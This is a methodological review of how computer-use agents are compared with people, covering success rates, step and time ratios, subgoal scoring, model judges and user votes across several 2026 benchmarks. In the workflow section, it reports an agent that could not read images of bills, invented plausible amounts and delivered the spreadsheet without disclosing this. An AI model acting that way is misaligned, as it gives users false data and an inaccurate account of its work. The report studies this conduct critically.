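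The table below gives the share of tasks each model completed. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to use graphical interfaces, ran only in its own version of the pixel interface.

| Model | Pixel | Set-of-Marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
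| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6% | not run | not run | not run |

GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 83.1% with the accessibility tree to 48.9% with pixels, although the tasks, checks and step limit stayed the same. The interface can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5 mini slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree but was 35 points behind it with pixels. Extra help on the screen didn't always improve results. Adding numbered marks to the screenshot lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by 6.8 points.

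The best interface can depend on how cluttered the page is. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 did better with pixels (86.1%) than with the accessibility tree (81.6%). With a medium amount of clutter, it did better with the tree (82.3%) than with pixels (72.6%). A study that used only uncluttered pages could therefore recommend the wrong interface for a cluttered website.

The pixel interface is the closest to what the human annotator had, but the annotator watched the page continuously and could see the cursor, while the agents worked from screenshots that didn't show it. The GPT models also ran through OpenAI's general chat interface instead of its computer-use tool. The researchers note that their results may therefore underestimate what these models can do in their usual products.

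### Steps that cover different amounts of work

For each task, the researchers also recorded whether the agent finished within the number of steps in the human reference, or within twice that number. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, as shares of all 2,910 tasks:

| Interface | Completed | Within human steps | Within twice human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 95.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% |
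| Accessibility tree | 89.6% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Set-of-Marks | 87.1% | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Pixel | 85.4% | 65.0% | 77.8% |

Browser-Use has the highest success rate but by far the lowest share within the human step count. The human references have a median of only two steps, so one extra step is often enough to exceed them. If the limit is twice the human step count, Browser-Use ranks first again.

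Even the 56.1% overstates the agent's efficiency, because a human step is one action, with consecutive key presses merged into one, while a Browser-Use step is a model turn of up to four actions. If the person needed two actions and the agent took two turns of three actions each, the agent took three times as many actions but still finished "within human steps". The limit of 20 steps also allows up to 80 actions with Browser-Use but only 20 with the other interfaces, which accounts for part of Browser-Use's higher success rate.

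### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

The human step count is a poor guide to how hard a component is for an agent. Nine component types take a person two steps or fewer, but the agents completed less than 60% of the tasks on them. Eight of the nine involve dragging something or setting a value on a scale. The success rates below are averages over all the models except UI-TARS and over all four interfaces.

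| Component | Human steps | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 1.7 | 24.4% |
| Divider between two panes | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with two handles | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Adjustable meter | 1.6 | 46.5% |
| Board with draggable cards | 1.4 | 52.1% |
| Date and time range picker | 10.5 | 48.9% |

The date and time picker takes a person about eight times as many steps as the divider, but the agents did better on the picker. The researchers found no component that was hard for people and easy for agents.

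In many of the failures on sliders and meters, the agent found the right control but couldn't set the right value. GPT-5.4 mini had to drag one server's load meter to 42%. The meter's bar was about 100 pixels long, so each pixel represented about one percentage point. The agent moved it from 15% to 28% in a series of overshoots and smaller corrections, then ran out of steps.

An agent is more likely to set the correct value by dragging when the bar is longer. Suppose its drags end around the point it aims for, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and only one whole-number percentage is correct. A drag aimed at the right place would set the correct value about 13% of the time on a 100-pixel bar, 38% on a 300-pixel bar, and 90% on a 1,000-pixel bar. A person has the same small target but can watch the value change while dragging and stop when it is right.

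In a different failure, GPT-5 mini had to move "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. Its first drag started one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. The agent later moved "Editor" as well but never put "Admin" back, so it failed the task. The first drag worked as a drag, and its raw coordinates were almost identical to those of the correct one.

It is uncertain how common each kind of failure is. The researchers used a program to sort 8,864 failed attempts and attributed 20.2% to setting a value wrongly and 11.2% to choosing the wrong target. But the program assigned a default cause based on the component. For example, it counted a failure on a slider as a problem with the value unless there was evidence in the log of another cause. When GPT-5.4 labeled a single model's failures, it attributed 31.6% to choosing the wrong target. A second AI model checked 20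 of the researchers' case studies and changed the category in five.

Other studies confirm that agents struggle with drags. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 65 imitation websites. The models passed only 12.4% of the parts that required dragging or drawing, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest skill. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during or just after the gesture. These figures come from only 17 sliders and signature fields, but every model did badly on them.

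Agents that set a slider exactly often pressed the arrow keys or typed the value instead of dragging. A person might also make a fine adjustment this way. Moving a slider 12 places with the keyboard can count as 12 actions, while a drag that misses counts as one. A step ratio would then make the keyboard look less efficient than the drag, even though only the keyboard set the right value.

Models seem to have particular trouble choosing where to release the mouse. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) used 60 tasks in Scratch, a programming language in which users snap blocks together, and each task needed one drag. All three models tested did better when given the correct starting point, but they were still poor at finding the end point. In the tests by Bout and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.2% of slider drags right from a single screenshot but only 7.6% of text selections.

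Training may close much of this gap. Bout and colleagues trained an open model on examples of drags and raised its overall score from 2.3% to 35.3%, above every other model they tested. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may be much better at such tasks.

*ComponentBench* has a harder set of 912 tasks, on which people average 5.2 steps. Working from pixels, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65.4% of the tasks, but only 34.1% within the human step count, and it took 9.5 times as long as a person. The researchers built this set around the kinds of interaction that agents still failed at, so it overstates the gap on ordinary websites.

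### The bias in timing only solved tasks

The time ratios in *ComponentBench* cover only the tasks that each agent solved. This keeps failed attempts out of the averages, but every agent's time comes from a different set of tasks.

| Model and interface | Tasks solved | Human mean time | Agent mean time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, pixel | 12.6% | 2.4 s | 15.5 s | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4, accessibility tree | 81.5% | 4.0 s | 31.9 s | 7.9 |
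| GPT-5.4, pixel | 83.8% | 4.2 s | 23.0 s | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 95.2% | 4.6 s | 32.6 s | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, pixel | 48.9% | 3.3 s | 71.8 s | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Set-of-Marks | 74.7% | 3.9 s | 14.2 s | 3.7 |

The ratio of UI-TARS's time to the person's covers only the tasks UI-TARS solved, which were quicker than average for the person. Those tasks took the person 2.4 seconds on average, half the mean for the whole benchmark, while the tasks it failed must have taken the person about 5.1 seconds on average. It is therefore misleading to compare this ratio with the one for GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree, which appears to be further from human speed but solved more than six times as many tasks.

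An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Two agents each solve ten easy tasks that take a person 2 seconds each, and both agents need 12 seconds per task. One of them also solves five harder tasks, which take a person 8 seconds each and the agent 80. The weaker agent has a ratio of 6 and the stronger one has a ratio of 8.7, although they are equally fast on every task both can solve.

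Comparing only the tasks that both sides solved removes this bias. *CUA-Universe* (2026) does this for 244 OSWorld tasks, which models attempted first with the graphical interface alone and then with typed commands also allowed. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 14.7 steps without commands and 19.0 with them. But on the tasks it solved both ways, the paper reports that commands reduced steps by a factor of 1.55.

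The two results can both be true, since the overall averages include failures and tasks solved only with commands or only without them. But the paper's averaging method also favors commands. For each task, it divides the steps without commands by the steps with them, and it takes the mean of these ratios. Suppose commands cut one task from 6 steps to 2 and lengthen another from 10 steps to 20. The ratios are 3 and 0.5, so their mean is 1.75 in favor of commands, although the total rose from 16 steps to 22. Dividing the other way gives a mean of about 1.17 in favor of working without commands. A geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, would at least favor the same condition whichever way the steps are divided.

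### Checking the human reference and the repeat runs

The references in *ComponentBench* come from one person, whose habits might have affected the results. The researchers therefore asked two more people to do 278 of the tasks, chosen to cover all 97 component types. All three people completed every task. Each person's action count averaged 1.05 times the median of the others', while agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times the human median on the tasks they solved. Agents therefore differed from people much more than people differed from each other.

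However, the three people were more alike than ordinary users would be. The new annotators followed the original procedure, so each did every task twice and only the shorter successful recording counted. ComponentBench's website, *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents*, calls the two recordings "cold" and "warm". The reference is the better of a person's two attempts, while the main results come from a single run by each agent. The 1.05 doesn't show how much people differ when they see a page for the first time.

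The researchers also ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks, with two of the interfaces. Each model's success rate changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, even though the outcomes of individual tasks changed. With pixels, GPT-5 mini completed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

Action counts were steadier between runs than times. The mean number of actions on solved tasks changed by at most 0.40, while the mean duration changed by up to 11 seconds. The researchers therefore base their claims about efficiency on actions. That is reasonable when an action means the same thing in every interface, but a Browser-Use turn is a different unit from a click, even if the counts are consistent between runs.

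### Graphical against command-line control

Interfaces can differ in more than how they present a page. With a command-line interface (CLI), an agent types commands and may never look at the application's window. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLI agents with agents using a graphical user interface (GUI) on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent had the same instructions, starting files and final checks. The GUI agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The CLI agents had to use a library of ready-made commands for each application, and the researchers told them not to edit the files directly.

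The best GUI agent, based on GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks and took an average of 455.8 seconds. The best CLI agent, based on the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% but took only 188.1 seconds. These agents differ in model as well as interface, so comparing the three models that ran with both interfaces is more informative. The last column divides the average time by the success rate.

| Model | Interface | Success | Mean time | Time per solved task |
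|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GUI | 59.1% | 456 s | 771 s |
| GPT-5.4 | CLI | 24.3% | 254 s | 1,047 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GUI | 55.9% | 346 s | 620 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | CLI | 24.3% | 249 s | 1,024 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GUI | 49.1% | 245 s | 500 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CLI | 25.2% | 209 s | 828 s |

All three models were faster per attempt with commands but slower per solved task, because they failed so often. GPT-5.5 was much faster, at 390 seconds per solved task, but it was not run with the GUI for comparison.

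Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by the GPT-5.5 agent and attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty commands. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, the library had no reliable way to add chapter labels, while GUI agents could add them through the normal menus. CLI agents did better on a four-page diagram. They created the pages and shapes directly, while GUI agents ran out of steps before finishing.

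The researchers then had an AI agent repair the commands, which raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%, with an average time of 162.6 seconds. The repairs used information from the scripts that check the tasks, so ordinary users shouldn't expect the same improvement. Still, the repairs show that the original result reflects the quality of the command library as much as command-line control.

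When Zhou and colleagues added menu paths and other step-by-step guidance to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4's average time as a GUI agent fell from 397.0 to 314.8 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Researchers who compare agents with people who already know the menus should therefore report whether the agents had such guidance.

*OpenComputer* (2026) gave the CLI agent more freedom, letting it write its own scripts and change files directly, and reached a different result. Its 343 tasks came from applications suited to command-line work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of them through the GUI in an average of 622 seconds, and 67.2% through the CLI in 141 seconds. Per solved task, it took about 210 seconds with the CLI, roughly a quarter of the 850 it took with the GUI. In the other study, the same model took longer per solved task with commands. The tasks also differed between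 the studies, but the freedom to write scripts is a likely reason for much of the difference in results.

The choice of tasks can also openly favor one side. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), CLI agents on phones took an average of 10.7 steps, about half as many as GUI agents. The 45 tasks came from a set designed to show the advantages of commands, such as filtering many items at once.

### Should a shortcut count as efficiency?

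Some people would say that an agent that avoids the interface has done a different task, rather than the same task more efficiently. Zhou and colleagues barred direct file edits partly for this reason. With unrestricted tools, it is hard to tell whether an agent succeeded by using the interface well or by bypassing the application. A user who needs the finished document would reply that the agent still saved time, whichever method it used.

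Both are right about different claims. Suppose a person needs 4 minutes for the average task in *OpenComputer* (an invented figure). By the times above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would take 2.6 times as long as the person through the GUI and 0.6 times as long through the CLI. The GUI ratio is the better measure of how efficiently the agent operates software made for people. The CLI ratio is closer to what a user would gain by handing over the work, as long as the result is correct. Readers who see only one ratio would have to guess which claim it supports.

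Whether people can use a shortcut also depends on who they are. Programmers can write scripts, and blind users with a screen reader rely on the accessibility tree. A fair comparison might therefore pair a CLI agent with someone who knows the command line, and a GUI agent with an experienced user of the program.

Shortcuts also require work that the agent's running time doesn't include. Someone has to build and repair the commands, and the work per task is small only if many tasks use them. Shortcuts may also be harder for users to supervise. *ClawGUI* (2026) points out that people can't observe command-line operations or step in, whereas they can watch an agent click through a form. In the invented comparison, the CLI agent finishes 99 seconds before the person. If the user then needs two minutes to open the file and check what the agent changed, the person would have been faster.

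## Comparing progress through subgoals and workflows

A person who clicks through menus and an agent that runs a script may have no actions in common, but they can change a document in the same ways. Researchers can compare those changes instead of the inputs. They choose a few subgoals, which are intermediate states required to complete the task, and record when each attempt reaches them. This reduces each attempt to a short list of states and times, whether it used hundreds of clicks or one long script.

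Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA include an example task in their instructions to the annotators of OSWorld-Pro, which is to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the result under a new name. The two attempts below are invented.

| Subgoal | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The presentation is open | Double-clicks the file | Script loads the file |
| There is a new slide at the end | Clicks the last slide, then New Slide | Script adds a slide |
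| The new slide has the right title | Clicks the title box and types | Script sets the title |
| The result is saved under the new name | Opens the File menu, clicks Save As, types the name, presses Enter | Script saves the file |

The person takes nine actions and the agent runs one command, so the ratio of agent steps to human steps would be 0.11, but both complete all four subgoals. If the script had put "Closing remarks" in the body of the slide instead of the title, the agent would have missed the third subgoal and reached the other three. A check of the final file would have failed both this agent and one that never found the presentation.

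Timing each subgoal works less well here. The person might reach the four subgoals after 4, 11, 18 and 30 seconds. The agent might spend 15 seconds writing the script and then reach all four within a second, so its total time is meaningful but its time for adding the slide isn't.

Subgoals that describe the document are also safer than subgoals that describe the windows on the screen. Suppose a researcher splits the last subgoal into opening the Save As window, entering the name and confirming. The script never opens that window, so it would fail a subgoal even though its file is correct. Even "the presentation is open" is risky, because a script can read a file without opening it in the presentation program.

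The number of subgoals also affects the score. The agent that misplaces the title gets 75% with four subgoals, but the same attempt gets 80% if the researcher splits "a new slide at the end" into adding the slide and putting it last. The share of subgoals completed is therefore comparable only between attempts scored against the same list.

### Subgoals in OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro, released in September 2026, has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. One task, with 13 subgoals, is to produce a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet, a written report and a slide deck. A language model split each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists.

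Annotators then went through one recorded agent attempt per task. At every step, they marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible in the current environment, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This gave the benchmark 67,264 human labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

The main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completes every subgoal that people considered feasible. Claude Opus 5's drop from 83.4% on OSWorld to 75.7% here doesn't show how much stricter subgoal scoring is, because the tasks also changed. They involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some use less common versions of Linux. Opus 5 was also not the best agent, as this selection of results shows:

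| Agent | Tasks completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |

Opus 5 and Sol complete almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 misses 14.4% of subgoals and Sol misses 6.9%. If all tasks had the same number of feasible subgoals, Opus 5 would miss about 59% of the subgoals in its unfinished tasks and Sol about 27%, so Sol's unfinished tasks would usually be closer to completion. Sol also takes fewer steps for each subgoal it completes, but it spends almost twice as many steps as Opus 5 on subgoals that turn out to be impossible.

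The labels also show which inputs fail. Only 41.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's drags and cursor movements made progress, compared with 74.3% for Opus 4.8. For clicks, the share rose from 86.3% to 92.5%. This suggests newer models have narrowed the gap in dragging that earlier benchmarks found.

The paper calls steps that don't serve any subgoal on the list "subgoal-irrelevant actions". Opus 5 took 59 of them in a row in one task. A click that misses the right button isn't one of these, because the agent was still working towards a subgoal. Annotators also link repeated checks of finished work to a subgoal, but they count a check as progress only if it changes the assessment of the work, for example by revealing a mistake. An agent that checks carefully and finds nothing wrong will therefore look less efficient than one that doesn't check and happens to be right.

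The human labels in OSWorld-Pro describe what agents did. No people did the tasks, so the benchmark has no human times or step counts to compare with the agents'. Researchers could add them by recording people doing the same tasks and labeling those recordings in the same way.

### How far to trust the model judge

Labeling every new agent by hand would take thousands of hours, so the NVIDIA team uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. The model receives the whole attempt at once, including all screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and answers the same four questions about each step. Judging all 305 attempts costs about $250.

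The team tested the judge on the attempts that people had labeled and compared it with reviewers who had labeled the same attempts without seeing the first annotator's answers. The first four rows give an F1 score that weights yes and no answers equally, and the last row gives the share of subgoals with the correct final status.

| Question | Model judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
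| Is it feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete it? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Was the subgoal completed in the end? | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge is nearly as good as a second person at deciding whether a subgoal was completed, but much worse at assessing feasibility and progress. It labeled 5.1% of its cases infeasible, while people labeled 15.3% infeasible. The main score avoids part of this problem by using people's labels for feasibility. Claims about wasted steps are less reliable because they depend on the judge's assessment of progress.

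A task counts as completed only if all its feasible subgoals do, so even a judge that is right about 94.1% of subgoals could misjudge many tasks. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right only $0.941^9 \approx 58\%$ of the time, compared with about 67% for the second person. Errors probably cluster in a few confusing attempts, which would make the real figures higher. The paper tests the judge on single subgoals and on the share of subgoals completed per task, but not on whether the whole task was completed, which the main score uses. Opus 4.8's two-point lead over Opus 5 amounts to six tasks in a single run, too few to rank the two models with this judge.

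Sol also judges its own attempts. The team finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol ranked four Claude models above itself on completed tasks. On completed subgoals, however, the three GPT-5.6 models have the three highest scores. The scores may be accurate, but a second judge from another company would make them easier to trust. The team couldn't use one because the other models it tried failed on requests with so many screenshots.

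### When the order is fixed

OSWorld-Pro lets an agent choose its method within a subgoal, so using a menu and using a keyboard shortcut count equally. It is much stricter about the order of subgoals. The annotators and the judge may assign each step only the subgoal assigned to the previous step or the one directly after it, and the judge's instructions forbid going back to an earlier one.

The team tried to make this fair by leaving out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on each other. But the quarterly review task still has subgoals that a person could reasonably do in another order. The list puts the agenda slide before the recommendations slide, though neither depends on the other. Someone might also create all three files first and fill them in afterwards. The rule then has no correct label for creating the written report (subgoal 4) right after the spreadsheet (subgoal 1).

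An agent that works in an unusual order could therefore lose credit for valid work. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, and a judge might still give the credit at a later step. A better list would state only the real dependencies. For example, the chart has to exist before it can go into the slide deck, but the agenda slide can be added at any time after the deck is created.

A subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks it complete at any step. An agent that adds an agenda slide and later deletes it by accident could still get full credit. Checking the final files would catch the missing slide, but such checks can also be wrong, so it makes sense to use both the judge and the file check.

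### People and agents doing the same jobs

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded people and agents doing 16 jobs in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The jobs included matching invoices, drafting a job description and designing a logo. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each job, which gave 48 human recordings. Another 64 recordings came from four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source coding agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

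The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter of their recordings involved AI tools, so the human side of the comparison includes some AI-assisted work. People who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while people who used it for the whole task were 17.7% slower.

The researchers needed a different unit because the recorded actions of people and agents were not comparable. The average human recording had 5,831 actions, because every key press and scroll movement counted separately. Merging consecutive ones reduced this to 981. The agents averaged 33.8 actions, so people took 173 times as many before merging and 29 times as many after. Even the merged actions were not equivalent to the agents' actions, since one agent action could enter an entire file.

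To divide a recording into workflow steps, the researchers first measured how much the screen changed between consecutive screenshots:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of the same pixel in the two screenshots, and $n$ is the number of values compared. A large result, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor, marks a possible boundary. But zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels, so a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then merged neighbouring segments that belonged together. For example, it combined adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders into one step, formatting the data sheet. The model also named each step's goal and grouped small steps into larger ones.

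The same model checked the result. It classified the actions as fitting the stated goal in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps. It classified 83.8% of human steps and 98.1% of agent steps as clearly distinct from their neighbours, which suggests that the human workflows were harder to divide cleanly. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.637 for fit with the goal and 0.781 for distinctness (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

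### How closely the workflows matched

The researchers then used the model to match steps in the human and agent workflows, and corrected its matches by hand. They calculated the share of all steps in both workflows that had a match. If a person's workflow has six steps and an agent's has four, and five of the person's steps match three of the agent's, then 8 of the 10 steps have a match, or 80%.

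Wang, Shao and colleagues report an 83.0% match between human and agent workflows in their main text, with almost all matched steps in the same order. In their more detailed results, the match was 74.6% across all pairs of people and agents, and 84.4% when they included only agents that reached the end of the job and people who worked without AI. Two people doing the same job matched by 83.5%, so the more capable agents followed human workflows about as closely as people followed each other's.

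The steps behind this apparently strong agreement are broad. Anyone asked to analyse a spreadsheet and present the results will probably open the data, analyse it and then make slides. One level further down, the agents' match was 34.9% with people who wrote programs and only 7.1% with people who didn't. Agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, even for design work, where people mostly used visual tools. Reporting the match at only one level would mislead.

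A matching workflow also doesn't mean that the work was good. One agent had to copy amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. The label for this step in its workflow was writing a script to extract data from the receipts. By that label, the agent did the same thing as a person who read the bills and typed in the amounts. Another agent couldn't read the company reports it had been given and looked for versions on the web.

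On automatic checks at several points in each job, the human freelancers had an average success rate of 84.6% and the agents 47.3%. The best agent, Manus, reached 53.0%. These are 2025 agents, and current ones would presumably do much better. The freelancers also did some things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the agents did.

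### Why agents were faster at these jobs

On the jobs that both sides completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people and 96.4% fewer actions. Yet on *ComponentBench*, every set-up took at least 3.7 times as long as the human reference. The two results fit together once the time ratio is split into two parts:

$$\frac{T_a}{T_h} = \frac{N_a}{N_h}\times\frac{\tau_a}{\tau_h}$$

$T$ is the total time, $N$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is the average time per action, for the agent ($a$) and the human ($h$). In the study of whole jobs, the time ratio $T_a/T_h$ was 0.117 and the action ratio $N_a/N_h$ was 0.036, so each agent action took roughly 3.3 times as long as a human one ($\tau_a/\tau_h$). The agents still finished far sooner because they took about one action for every 28 that a person took.

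An agent can save steps by writing a script, since one script can replace hundreds of manual edits. On *ComponentBench*, a person needs fewer than three steps on average, so a script can save almost nothing. If an agent takes as many actions as the person but each action takes five times as long, the agent is five times slower overall.

The speed comparison covers only jobs that both humans and agents finished, and agents often failed where a program was little help, such as reading scanned bills. The agents' speed is therefore evidence about jobs that suit programs. The researchers could also time ChatGPT Agent and Manus only to the nearest minute.

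The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per job, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per successful job of about $29 for the freelancers, $2.70 for OpenHands with GPT-4o and $4.80 with Claude Sonnet 4. These rough figures leave out the cost of checking the work, which could include a long search for an invented number in a tidy spreadsheet.

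Dividing a job into workflow steps can also help people decide what to delegate. The agent Manus failed one data analysis job because it got stuck at the step of finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than when a person did it alone.

### What users reward

Subgoals and workflows don't show whether users would be happy with an attempt. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users judged this directly. A user enters a task, and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user chooses the better attempt or declares a tie, and marks whether each attempt was correct. After filtering, 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained.

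They converted the votes into Elo scores, which chess players also use. If agents $A$ and $B$ have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted chance that users prefer $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 came first in the Arena with a score of 1167. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call other tools, came fifth with 1043. The gap implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to CoAct-1 in about 67% of direct comparisons. CoAct-1 had a leading reported score of 60.1% on the corrected version of OSWorld, but users marked only 41.8% of its attempts as correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld and two web benchmarks but above it in the Arena.

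Part of the reversal comes from the tasks. Arena users write short and often vague requests, and the ranking changed when the researchers separated the tasks that resembled OSWorld's from the rest. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks. CoAct-1's result is also based on only 110 votes. The reversals therefore don't prove that users and automatic checks would disagree about the same attempts.

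Correctness had the strongest influence on the votes. When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently prefer the one with fewer steps or the faster one. The votes may not reflect how much people mind waiting, however. Users voted after watching replays built from images taken before and after each action, which probably hid much of the delay, and many were paid participants who didn't need the result.

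Users did reward some behaviors that add steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none, though agents that asked many did worse. In a closer study of 100 cases, users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made visible progress or tried to correct its mistakes. CoAct-1's successful attempts averaged about three steps, so it would look extremely efficient, but when its tools failed, the replay didn't show users what had gone wrong.

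Users' judgments also vary. When three people independently labeled 100 attempts, their agreement on which agent was better was 0.72 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the votes compare agents with each other, but researchers could compare agents with people by using a recording of a person as one of the two anonymous attempts.

### What a report should publish

A useful comparison gives success, effort, time and cost separately, so that readers can see which differ. The invented results below are for one agent and a group of practised users on 100 office tasks.

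| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88% | 81% |
| Actions per task, on the 74 tasks both completed | 22 | 31 |
| Model turns per task, same 74 tasks | none | 14 |
| Time per task, same 74 tasks | 3.1 min | 4.4 min |
| Time per attempt, all tasks | 3.6 min | 6.0 min |
| Cost per attempt | $1.80 | $0.45 |
| Tools allowed | Mouse, keyboard, web search | Mouse, keyboard, web search |
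| Subgoals reached: finding the data | 98% | 97% |
| Subgoals reached: building the chart | 95% | 74% |

The agent costs a quarter as much as a person but is slower and completes fewer tasks. The last two rows show its main weakness, which the success rate alone would not reveal. Readers can also calculate other measures, such as the expected time to a correct result.

Along with the numbers, the report should define what counts as an action and state the step limit, the model and its reasoning effort, the program that connects the model to the computer, and the number of runs. It should describe the human participants in as much detail as Cowley and colleagues recommend. If the agent was allowed to write code, the report should state how often it did and whether the participants could do the same.

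Reports of results by subgoal need to include the full list of subgoals, any required order, and how well the judge agrees with people on the verdict used in the score. Dong and colleagues point out that every additional judge is another measuring instrument that researchers have to validate. They also recommend separating the causes of failure. In their audit, they classified each genuine failure by the earliest mistake that caused the attempt to fail. Mistakes in planning and in checking results were more common than mistakes in carrying out a plan, such as wrong clicks.

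Finally, researchers should publish the recordings wherever privacy allows. Other groups could then divide the same attempts into different subgoals, or use a different judge, and check whether the comparison between the agent and people changes.
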